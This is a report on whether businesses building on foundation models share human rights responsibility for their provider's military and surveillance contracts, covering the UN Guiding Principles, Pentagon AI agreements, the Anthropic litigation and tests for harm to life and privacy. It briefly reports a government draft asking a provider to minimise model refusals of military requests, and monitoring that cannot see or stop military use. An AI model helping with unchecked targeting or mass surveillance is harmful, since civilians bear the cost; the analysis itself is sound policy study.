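# Responsibility of businesses that build on AI models for their provider's military and surveillance work

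## Who are the parties, and what does human rights due diligence ask?

Business and human rights is the field of policy and law that deals with what companies owe to the people their activities affect. One of its newer problems comes from how companies sell artificial intelligence. A few companies develop foundation models, which are large, general-purpose AI models that many different products can run on. Thousands of other businesses pay to build chatbots, search tools and writing aids on these models. Some of the model companies also sell to armed forces, intelligence services, police and border agencies. If one of those agencies uses a model to harm people, does a shop or a software firm that pays for the same model bear any of the responsibility?

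Most answers start from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (UNGPs, 2011), which are 31 non-binding principles on what states and businesses should do about human rights harms. To apply them, we first need to know who sells what to whom.

### The supply chain

The chain starts with the provider, a company such as Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, that develops a foundation model and sells access to it. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from the company's stock-market filing, that it took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 from metered use of its models and from subscriptions. Firms that build products on a model pay for metered use. Their software sends a request to the model through an application programming interface (API), a standard connection between programs, the model returns an answer, and the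 provider bills for the traffic.

Many firms buy through a cloud reseller instead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models, according to Rijo. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells Claude to business clients through its Bedrock platform. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over the next decade. A firm that buys through Bedrock therefore contracts with a company that is also Anthropic's supplier and shareholder.

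The next party after the provider or reseller is the deployer, a business that builds a product on the model or uses it in its own work. The last is the end user, such as a shopper who types a question into a help window or an employee who asks for a meeting summary.

The provider's military and surveillance customers are outside this chain. They include armed forces, intelligence services, police and border agencies, and their contractors. They buy from the same provider, sometimes through the same reseller, but have no dealings with the deployer, which may not know they exist. The UN Human Rights Council's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a report by the Council's working group on business, notes that defence and intelligence bodies are using AI systems with little or no transparency.

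Published descriptions of the AI value chain tend to leave out the model provider's other customers. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) is among the most detailed. BSR is a nonprofit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Its chain has five parts: suppliers of data, foundation model developers, downstream developers, deployers and individual users. BSR places regulators, investors and researchers around the chain. In one example, an imaginary software company pays an AI lab for access to its model, builds a tool that summarises video calls, and sells the tool to a drug company, whose employees use it. The lab's other customers do not appear, presumably because BSR set out to follow harms along the path that leads to a given product. An army that used the lab's model would be at the end of a separate chain, connected to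 the first only through the lab.

### Three invented firms

Three imaginary businesses make the question easier to handle. None of them exists.

Firm A has 12 staff. It sells a customer-service assistant, which it built on a provider's foundation model, and it pays the provider $20,000 a year.

Firm B is a retailer based in the European Union, with 30,000 staff and a yearly turnover of €10 billion. It uses the same model as Firm A.

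Firm C builds the model into a product that it sells to a border agency.

If the provider also sells the model to an army, all three firms share a supplier with that army. Firm C has a further concern because the border agency is its client and could harm people using a product that Firm C made and sold. Firms A and B have no such client.

### Two meanings of "deployer"

All three firms are deployers in the sense used here. Other documents classify them differently, which can easily confuse readers who move between those documents.

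The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* uses "deploy" to mean making a system available for others to use, so the seller is the deployer. Under the EU's AI Act, the deployer is the buyer, because Article 3 defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". The OECD points out this difference in a note and adds that the Act's deployers are closer to the companies it calls users.

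| | EU AI Act | OECD guidance | BSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Downstream provider | Group 2: designs, builds, deploys or operates AI systems | Downstream developer |
| Firm B | Deployer | Group 3: uses AI systems | Deployer |
| Firm C | Downstream provider | Group 2 | Downstream developer |

A "downstream provider" in the Act is a business that offers an AI system containing a model, whether the model is its own or someone else's. Firm B's place in the table is the least certain, because if it built its own system on the model and ran it under its own name, it would also count as a provider under the Act, and the OECD might move it into Group 2.

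This report's terms differ from the Act's in two other ways. The Act's definition of a deployer includes public authorities, so the border agency that buys from Firm C is a deployer in EU law, but here it is a surveillance customer. "Provider" here always means the company that developed the foundation model, never a firm such as A or C that sells a product with the model inside. This report uses "deployer" instead of the simpler "customer" because armies are customers too.

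### Protect, respect, remedy

The UNGPs have three parts. States must protect people from human rights abuse by others, including businesses, through laws, regulation and courts. Businesses should respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and deal with the harms they are involved in. When businesses harm people, states must ensure that the victims can get an effective remedy, such as an apology, compensation or a guarantee that the harm will stop. The UNGPs' term for a human rights harm, past or possible, is "adverse impact".

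The second part matters most for a deployer. Under the United Nations commentary, businesses have this responsibility whether or not states meet their own obligations. A company involved in an army's abuse therefore cannot use the government's failure to act as an excuse. The commentary also separates this responsibility from legal liability, which remains a matter for national law, so a firm may fall short of the UNGPs without breaking any law.

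Although the standard is voluntary, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed it unanimously in June 2011, and legislators have since built on it in France (2017) and Germany (2021), according to *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* by the campaign group Privacy International. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which are also voluntary, take the same approach.

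The UNGPs apply to firms of every size, sector, location and ownership. Firm A, with 12 staff, has the same responsibility to respect human rights as Firm B, with 30,000. Size affects only how a firm meets that responsibility. A small company can manage with less paperwork and more informal procedures, but if the harm is severe, it has to take measures to match. The working group repeated the point for small firms that buy AI, and acknowledged that many of them lack the money and expertise to understand what they have bought. The OECD advises small firms to pool the work with others where they can.

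### The steps of due diligence

Human rights due diligence is how a business finds out about the harms it is involved in and deals with them. It resembles the checks a company makes before a merger, except that it looks at risks to other people, whether or not they cost the company anything. The UNGPs divide it into four steps.

1. Assess. The firm identifies the people whom its own activities or its business relationships harm or could harm. It should draw on human rights expertise and, as far as its size allows, talk to the people affected.
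2. Act. The firm gives someone the job of responding, with a budget and the authority to make decisions, and then takes the action that its degree of involvement calls for.
3. Track. The firm checks whether its response is working, using numbers where it has them and the views of those affected.
4. Communicate. The firm tells outsiders what it has done, above all when the people affected raise concerns. If its work carries a risk of severe harm, it should publish formal reports.

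The OECD's version has six steps, but the content is nearly the same. It adds a first step, writing responsible conduct into the company's policies, and a last one, helping to repair harm. The UNGPs also expect both but list them separately from due diligence.

A firm should repeat due diligence before it enters a new relationship or makes a major decision, when its operating environment changes, and periodically. News of a provider's first military contract would seem to be such a change, though the UNGPs do not give this example because they were written more than a decade before these contracts became an issue for chatbot makers.

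A company with many suppliers and clients does not have to examine them all at once. It may start with the areas where the risk to people is greatest, and if it cannot deal with every harm together, it should begin with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people suffer it and whether anyone can put it right. Death and torture are grave and cannot be undone, though they sometimes affect few people. Firm A's most likely harms arise in its own service, for example if its assistant leaks a caller's personal details. But the gravest harm connected to its business, however remotely, may be one that the provider's military customer does far away with a tool that Firm A has never seen.

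### Cause, contribute, directly linked

How much a firm must do depends on which of the UNGPs' three categories of involvement it falls into. The UNGPs set out the duties in each category but do not define "cause" or "contribute", so the wording for the second category below draws on BSR.

- A firm causes a harm when its own actions or omissions bring the harm about, and it should then stop and repair the damage.
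- A firm contributes to a harm when it adds to what others do, or enables or encourages them to do it, and it should then stop its own part, help to repair the damage, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains.
- A harm is directly linked to a firm when the firm has not contributed to it but a business relationship connects it to the firm's operations, products or services, and the firm should then use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm.

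Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of whoever is causing the harm. In the third case, the firm does not have to pay to repair the harm, though it may choose to help. If it has no leverage, it should try to gain some, for instance by acting with other firms, and if that fails, it should consider ending the relationship.

A harm may also have none of these three connections to the firm, a case the UNGPs do not name. The firm then has no responsibility under the UNGPs to act on it, whatever its staff or buyers may feel.

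### A contract between other people

Most discussions of supply chains deal with harm from either the making or the use of what a company sells. For example, a clothing company may need to examine the factory where children may have sewn its shirts, while a maker of surveillance cameras may need to examine the police force that may use them against protesters. Firm C's dealings with the border agency are of the second kind, and the UNGPs apply to them without much difficulty.

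For Firms A and B, the provider's sale to an army fits neither pattern. The army harms nobody in the making of Firm A's assistant, and nobody uses the assistant to hurt anyone. The harm comes from a contract between the provider and the army. Firm A is not a party to that contract, probably cannot read its terms, and would get no notice if they changed. Yet Firm A and the army are still connected, because they may be using the same model and both pay the company that develops it.

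Existing guidance for businesses that buy AI gives limited help here. The UN Human Rights Council report says that AI value chains are so complex that it is unclear who is accountable for a harm, and that companies tend to pass accountability down the chain. But its business examples, such as hiring software, credit scoring and personalised prices, mostly concern what a buyer's own system does to people. It also concentrates on AI made for specific tasks, whereas the same foundation model can serve both a shop and an army.

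Under the UNGPs, a company's business relationships include the entities in its value chain, so Firm A clearly has a business relationship with its provider. The wording does not settle whether the army's conduct is linked, through the provider, to Firm A's own operations, products or services, or only to the provider's. If it is linked to Firm A's, Firm A should use whatever leverage it has over its provider. If it is not, and Firm A has not contributed to the harm in some other way, the UNGPs do not require it to do anything about the army, however severe the abuse.

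## What have AI providers agreed with military and surveillance agencies?

How Firms A, B and C should act depends partly on what their provider has sold and to whom. Much of this information is now public for the largest American providers, because a news organisation sued for the contracts and Anthropic sued the government. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) all agreed in 2025 to develop AI tools for the US military. Anthropic and OpenAI have stated limits on surveillance and weapons, but outsiders can check very little about how those limits work in practice.

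Some of these companies used to refuse such work. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban in 2025. Google's ban had covered surveillance and technologies whose main purpose is to injure people.

Anthropic started early. Judge Rita Lin, who heard its case in San Francisco, sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. (The Department of Defense has also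 called itself the Department of War since September 2025. "The Pentagon" here covers both names.)

### The contracts of 2025

The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are worth up to $200 million each. The Intercept dates all four to July 2025, while the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* puts OpenAI's in June. Through a freedom of information lawsuit, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork, many of them heavily redacted.

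Under these contracts the companies build prototypes intended to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses include logistics, intelligence, warfighting and automated decisions. The companies also advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and what future ones may do, and send engineers and policy staff to join simulated exercises. In return, they may receive test data for military uses and briefings on military missions and threats.

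All four contracts provide for the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This matters to anyone who buys the same provider's ordinary product, because The Intercept's account leaves open whether the refinement is limited to the military versions or also improves the models that shops and software firms rent. If it also improved the commercial models, Firm A's assistant would have benefited from the military work, although this would not make Firm A a participant in it.

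Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. She pointed out that companies with "red lines" on autonomous weapons had signed contracts that mention autonomous systems. Such contracts do not necessarily cross those lines, since an autonomous system can be a supply vehicle or a program that watches a computer network. The contracts do show that the companies knew they were working on tools for war, but not which tools the military went on to use or in which operation.

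### What Anthropic allowed and what it refused

Anthropic's limits are the best documented because Judge Lin had to describe them. For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes step in, and makes users agree to a usage policy.

Anthropic has much less control over the military version of Claude. A monitoring tool gives each request a risk score, but the tool cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Once the Pentagon has installed the model, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what the Pentagon types into it. The usage policy for military work is therefore a contractual promise that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means.

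That policy was also looser than the one commercial buyers accept. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and fire on targets without a person confirming each one. The surveillance ban did not mention people outside the United States. Under the weapons ban, a model could still suggest targets to an officer who made the decision.

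A dispute at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, illustrates how much the versions differ. In 2025 the agency was using the commercial model, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for its mission. Firm A could not learn from the commercial policy what an army may do with Claude.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

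In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the company's limits on surveillance and weapons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. Anthropic argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Michael replied that a supplier whose terms went beyond the law was seeking a veto over military operations.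 He also alleged that Anthropic had offered exceptions only if the Pentagon phoned for permission in real time. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

Both sides accepted that the law binds the military, but they disagreed about whether the law is enough. A provider that agrees to "all lawful uses" adds no limit of its own, so the buyer can use the model for anything its government permits under its own reading of the rules.

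The talks then collapsed within a few days.

- **9 January 2026.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.
- **24 February.** Hegseth told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it.
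- **26 February.** Amodei refused in public and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.
- **27 February.** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label.
- **3 March.** Hegseth signed the formal designation, and Anthropic received the letter the next day.

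Hegseth went further than the label in his announcement, declaring that "no contractor, supplier, or partner that does business with the United States military" could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the order covered work with no military connection. If a software firm like Firm A had sold a single licence to a US base, it would have had to stop paying for Claude in a help window for shoppers.

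More than a hundred of Anthropic's enterprise clients contacted it to ask about the consequences of the threat, and several law firms suggested that military contractors reconsider their ties with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

### Two courts, two results

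Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Judge Lin heard the case about a procurement law on sabotage of national security systems. She suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

Judge Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to answer beforehand. She also held that the label did not fit the statute, which concerns adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, because Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. The government's lawyers did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic and conceded that no statute supported it. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

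The government was likely to contest the ruling, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). It had already appealed the March order, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the other court ruled.

The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, two to one, on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. It cited Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models could shut down and make important operations fail. Judge Lin had found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot shut down an installed model. The two positions may be compatible if the worry is that a model might refuse a task halfway through, rather than that the company might turn it off.

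The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

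As of November 2026, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its sensitive systems, but its attempt to ban contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic had no legal support. Congress may narrow the Pentagon's power further. A defence bill contained wording that would stop the Pentagon from labelling a US company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a forum post by someone who attended the July hearing.

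### When did the Pentagon stop using Claude?

Removing Anthropic's products took longer than the six months Trump had allowed. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials planned to finish moving classified work within weeks. In October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a summary of the BBC's report by 吳 (2026), *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*.

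Several people told the BBC that the military kept using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. It had built Claude into its main intelligence systems, where the model sorted satellite images and drone footage and helped identify possible targets. A former defence official said that removing it would be painful.

Anthropic may still have military or surveillance customers even if the Pentagon has dropped Claude. Judge Lin mentions news reports from April that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. She also describes continuing talks between Anthropic and several government agencies about how best to use it. Anthropic announced the model for defensive cybersecurity, and her order does not show what the NSA did with it.

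### OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified networks

As Anthropic lost its place, its competitors moved onto the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI reportedly reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline expired. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed".

The Intercept obtained a version of OpenAI's contract with that date. Under it, OpenAI places engineers with the military to help personnel use the system, and the military may send them to support combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. The government blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight".

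OpenAI says that its signed agreement prohibits using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, or high-stakes automated decisions. That is one more than the two uses Anthropic refused, at least on paper. Because of redactions, the public cannot read how the contract defines "domestic" or "direct", or who decides whether a use is prohibited. In a memo to staff that a news site later published, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". This was the opinion of a competitor who had just lost the business, and he did not provide the contract text.

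In two other documents in the release, the Pentagon asks OpenAI to minimise how often its model refuses military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts the government had released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision. The documents are therefore good evidence that someone on the government's side wanted a more compliant model, but not of what OpenAI agreed to supply.

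Even less is public about Google's and xAI's agreements. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents the government released on either company, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, where such a section would most likely be. Neither company answered its questions. A deployer that uses either company's models therefore cannot read any contractual limit or reliably say that none exists.

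### Microsoft, Amazon and the rest

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with a wider group of companies. The German broadcaster DW counted seven: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that builds open models. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle and gives the agreed purpose as "lawful operational use". The Decoder guesses that the other companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one unnamed company said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations.

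The table lists what each company has agreed with US agencies and the limits that are public.

| Provider | Agreements | Public limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pentagon, July 2025; offer to all branches of the US government, August 2025; Pentagon use ended by October 2026 | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California; 吳 |
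| OpenAI | Pentagon, June or July 2025; classified networks, February 2026 | No mass domestic surveillance; no directing of autonomous weapons; no high-stakes automated decisions | The Intercept |
| Google | Pentagon, July 2025; classified networks, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | The Intercept; The Decoder |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Pentagon, July 2025; classified networks, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | The Intercept; The Decoder |
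| Microsoft | Pentagon classified networks, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | DW; The Decoder |
| Amazon Web Services | Pentagon classified networks, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | DW; The Decoder |
| Nvidia, Reflection | Pentagon classified networks, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | DW; The Decoder |
| Oracle | Pentagon classified networks, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | The Decoder |

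Because Amazon is also in the table, a firm that buys Claude through its Bedrock platform would still be paying a company with its own Pentagon agreement even if Anthropic had no military customers left. Hardware makers have military contracts too. *When algorithms go to war*, published in June 2026 by Privacy International and the Dutch peace organisation PAX, surveys such contracts across the technology industry and includes the chip and network makers AMD, Cisco, IBM and Nvidia. It argues that technology companies and arms makers, once separate industries, are merging. Google, for instance, works with the arms maker Lockheed Martin on AI for fighter jets and missiles, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

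Executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir, a data analysis company with many military contracts, have also accepted commissions as officers in the US Army Reserve. The commissions show that the companies and the army are close, but a deployer cannot learn from them what the army may do with Meta's models.

The record is mostly American because American courts and transparency law produced it. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and the Chinese developers may have military customers even though they are not in the table. The *Global Military AI Tracker*, last updated in June 2026, lists military AI activity in all 73 countries it covers. But its definition of a partnership includes developers whose technology is "credibly positioned" for military use, so an entry does not prove a contract.

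Many Chinese developers and some Western ones publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. An army therefore needs no contract to use one, and the developer may never learn of the use. A business that builds on an open-weight model would learn little about the model's military use from a list of its developer's military contracts.

### What is known about use in operations

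Evidence about operations is weaker than evidence about contracts because it comes mostly from journalists' unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The newspaper also reported that the military had relied on Claude in the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

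One official document, Michael's March memorandum, supports the general claim that Claude was in use during operations. In it, he complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in warfighting systems "during a time of active military operations". He later said he was referring to a comment by one Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

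No public evidence connects a particular model to a particular death. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, and he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models, so a deployer that asked Anthropic the same question could expect no better answer. Emirates 24/7 reports that American technology companies helped Israel track targets in Gaza and Lebanon, and that the number of civilians killed raised fears that the tools had contributed to the deaths. Whether any of these uses breaches human rights depends on the law and on facts that the contracts do not contain.

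### Immigration agencies and police

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the US immigration and border agencies, had access to Claude until early 2026. After Trump's order, the department's leaders told staff to block all its users from Anthropic's tools. Judge Lin found that the department had ordered an end to its use of Anthropic's products. Her order does not show which of the department's agencies used Claude, or whether they used it to look for migrants or to write memos.

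The providers' stated limits on surveillance would give little protection to people at a border. Anthropic's limit covers the surveillance of Americans, and most people who apply for a visa or cross a border to seek asylum are not American. OpenAI's limit on "domestic" surveillance might cover migrants already in the country, but that depends on a definition that is not public.

Police forces and border agencies can also get a model without dealing with its provider, by buying a product from a firm like Firm C. Defence contractors already sell products with Claude built in to the government for military use. The provider may have no contract with the agency in such a sale, so the sale may not appear in the table above or in the provider's announcements. The firm that made the sale would know about it, as Firm C knows about its own sale to a border agency.

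## When is a military or surveillance use a human rights harm?

Due diligence starts by identifying who might suffer, which of their rights is at stake, and how the use of the model would affect that right. A contract between an AI provider and an army is not in itself an adverse impact, because signing it takes away nobody's rights. Using a chatbot to draft an army's leave rosters harms nobody's rights, but using it under the same contract to choose houses to bomb may harm the rights of the people in them.

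A firm can act before anyone has died or a court has ruled. In *Business & Human Rights in the Arms Trade*, a draft brief for investors, law professor Van Ho (2026) argues that companies should act on credible allegations without demanding the proof a criminal court would need. Van Ho treats reports from UN investigators and the International Committee of the Red Cross as always credible.

Van Ho also counts some sales as adverse impacts before any violation takes place. In one example, a state that has repeatedly invaded its neighbours buys a part for its warships and invades again five years later. The sale was an adverse impact because it made another war more likely, although the seller would not automatically be responsible for everything that followed. This is broader than the usual meaning of the term, since nobody could have named the victims at the time of the sale. But it fits the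 stricter checks that the UN recommends in conflicts, which cover a company's effect on the conflict as well as on individuals.

### The right to life and the laws of war

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, forbids governments to take life arbitrarily. In peacetime, police may kill only when there is no other way to protect life. The covenant still applies during an armed conflict, but where it conflicts with the laws of war, those laws define what counts as a violation. Soldiers may therefore kill enemy soldiers who have not surrendered, and a company whose product helped them would not be involved in an adverse impact for that reason alone. But the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, holds that a state violates the right to life if it kills people through an act of aggression.

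Three rules govern attacks:

- Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military targets apart from civilians and civilian buildings, and may aim only at the fighters and military targets.
- Proportionality: attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precaution: attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, choose methods that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to break the other rules.

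An attack on a military target may lawfully kill some civilians, so a civilian death does not by itself prove a violation. Whether the attack was lawful depends on what the attackers knew, or could have found out, at the time. Outsiders seldom have that information, so a deployer that reads about a deadly airstrike usually cannot tell whether it was unlawful, though it may have good reason to ask.

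### Surveillance and the right to privacy

Article 17 of the same covenant prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence. From this and similar clauses in regional treaties, courts and UN experts have developed a test with three parts:

- Legality: a published law must authorise the surveillance, and it must be clear enough for people to foresee when the state may watch them.
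- Necessity: the surveillance must serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing serious crime, that a less intrusive method would not achieve.
- Proportionality: the gain must justify the intrusion, given how many people the state watches, for how long and with what safeguards.

"Proportionality" thus means something different here from what it means in war, where it compares civilian harm with military advantage.

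A phone tap on one suspect under a judge's warrant can usually be justified under human rights law. Collecting everyone's calls is much harder to justify, but in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have safeguards at every stage, including independent authorisation. It ruled against the United Kingdom because the British system lacked some of these safeguards.

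Everyone has a right to privacy, whatever their nationality. The limits on surveillance that AI providers have published are narrower and mainly protect Americans or people inside the United States. The US government has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not bind it outside its own territory, but UN human rights bodies reject that reading. A company that follows the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs) cannot rely on the US reading, because the principles expect companies to respect internationally recognised human rights.

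### Five uses compared

The table applies these tests to five things that an agency might do with a foundation model.

| Use | Main test | Usually no harm to rights | Likely harm to rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Laws of war | Ordering food or spare parts | Sending shells to a unit that is attacking civilians |
| Translation of intelligence | Privacy; right to life if an attack follows | Translating captured military orders | Translating private calls that the state intercepted unlawfully |
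| Target selection | Distinction, proportionality, precaution | Officers verify each suggestion and reject bad ones | Officers attack homes on a suggestion that nobody checked |
| Bulk analysis of citizens' data | Legality, necessity, proportionality | Narrow searches under a clear law, with independent oversight | Profiling a whole population or picking out government critics |
| Tracking of migrants | Privacy; the ban on returning people to persecution or torture | Checking documents at a crossing | Locating asylum seekers in order to send them back to danger |

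Logistics carries the lowest risk, but a company can be involved in a war without being near the fighting. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights explained in *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (2020) that direct military, logistical or financial support can link a business closely to an armed conflict, even if it did not mean to support either side. The laws of war then bind its managers and staff, who may face prosecution if they break them. The link does not make the support unlawful.

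Translation can contribute to a human rights harm even though the model only changes the language. An error could put the wrong person on a target list, and an accurate translation of an unlawfully intercepted call makes the intrusion worse, because more officials can understand it.

Target selection is the use that most directly puts lives at risk, but sellers may call it something else. Shift's *Business Model Red Flags*, a guide from a nonprofit that specialises in the UNGPs, warns that products for "situational awareness", "object recognition" or "decision support" may end up supporting attacks. Such tools can also speed up decisions so much that human judgement plays little part. An officer's approval of each strike is therefore a safeguard only if the officer has the time and information to refuse.

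Bulk analysis can feed into targeting. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, warned in *Human rights due diligence (HRDD) of tech infrastructure services in conflict settings* (2026) of the danger to life from linking surveillance data to weapon systems. It added that the data sometimes comes from technology companies' non-military services.

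Ordinary commercial products can be used for surveillance. In 2025 journalists alleged that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store and process large numbers of intercepted Palestinian communications. According to Shift, Microsoft said it had not known about this use, and it launched an external review. Microsoft concluded that some of the use broke its terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and disabled specific cloud and AI services.

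Firm C's border agency may lawfully control who enters the country, so the sale alone harms no one. Whether harm follows depends on how the agency uses the product. If the product helps find small boats at sea, for instance, the agency could use it to rescue the passengers or to force them back.

### The arms industry's objection

Arms makers generally answer these concerns by saying that governments already decide who may buy weapons. States license arms exports, and the Arms Trade Treaty obliges its members to refuse a licence where there is an overriding risk of serious violations. *Human Rights Due Diligence Within the Arms Industry* (Baydas, 2025) reports companies' arguments that the UNGPs do not apply to a sector so closely tied to governments, and that licensing is sufficient due diligence. *Human rights due diligence in the global defence industry* (Verbrugge, Verbruggen and Merket,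 2025) found that the industry had long assumed that regulation and voluntary arms control would suffice. An AI provider that accepts "all lawful uses" similarly relies on the government's judgement.

*Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* (2022), a UN Working Group note that also covers dual-use (military and civilian) software and cloud services, rejects the argument that a licence can replace due diligence, because a company's responsibility is separate from its government's. The Working Group also doubted that licensing protects people well, because governments rely on arms makers for their own defence, value the jobs, and use exports to keep allies. Under the treaty, a state may even license a sale to an abusive army if it judges that those weapons carry no clear risk. Courts seldom intervene. A French appeals court held that licences were part of foreign policy and exempt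 from review, while Dutch and Spanish courts refused to let human rights groups challenge them.

Baydas, a programme director at the American Bar Association's Center for Human Rights, gives the example of Yemen. From 2015 to 2021, the US Defense Department administered at least $54.6 billion in military support to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Sales continued despite UN findings that the Saudi-led coalition had carried out indiscriminate airstrikes that might amount to war crimes. A company can be more cautious than its government. Itochu, a Japanese trading company, had made an agreement with the Israeli arms maker Elbit at the request of Japan's defence ministry. It cancelled this after the International Court of Justice ordered provisional measures in South Africa's genocide case against Israel in January 2024.

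The working group and Baydas are right about what the UNGPs require, because the principles apply to every sector. Legislators have been more receptive to the industry. For example, Baydas notes that the EU excluded arms sales from the CSDDD because export controls already cover them.

The industry's complaint that it lacks information is stronger. Baydas answers that arms makers often train their buyers and maintain the equipment for years, so they see how the buyers use it. That is less true of AI, since a provider may see nothing of what happens on a classified network. The licensing argument also fits AI poorly, because a provider that sells to its own country's army ordinarily needs no export licence, so no licensing authority has checked the sale.

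### Does arming democracies protect human rights?

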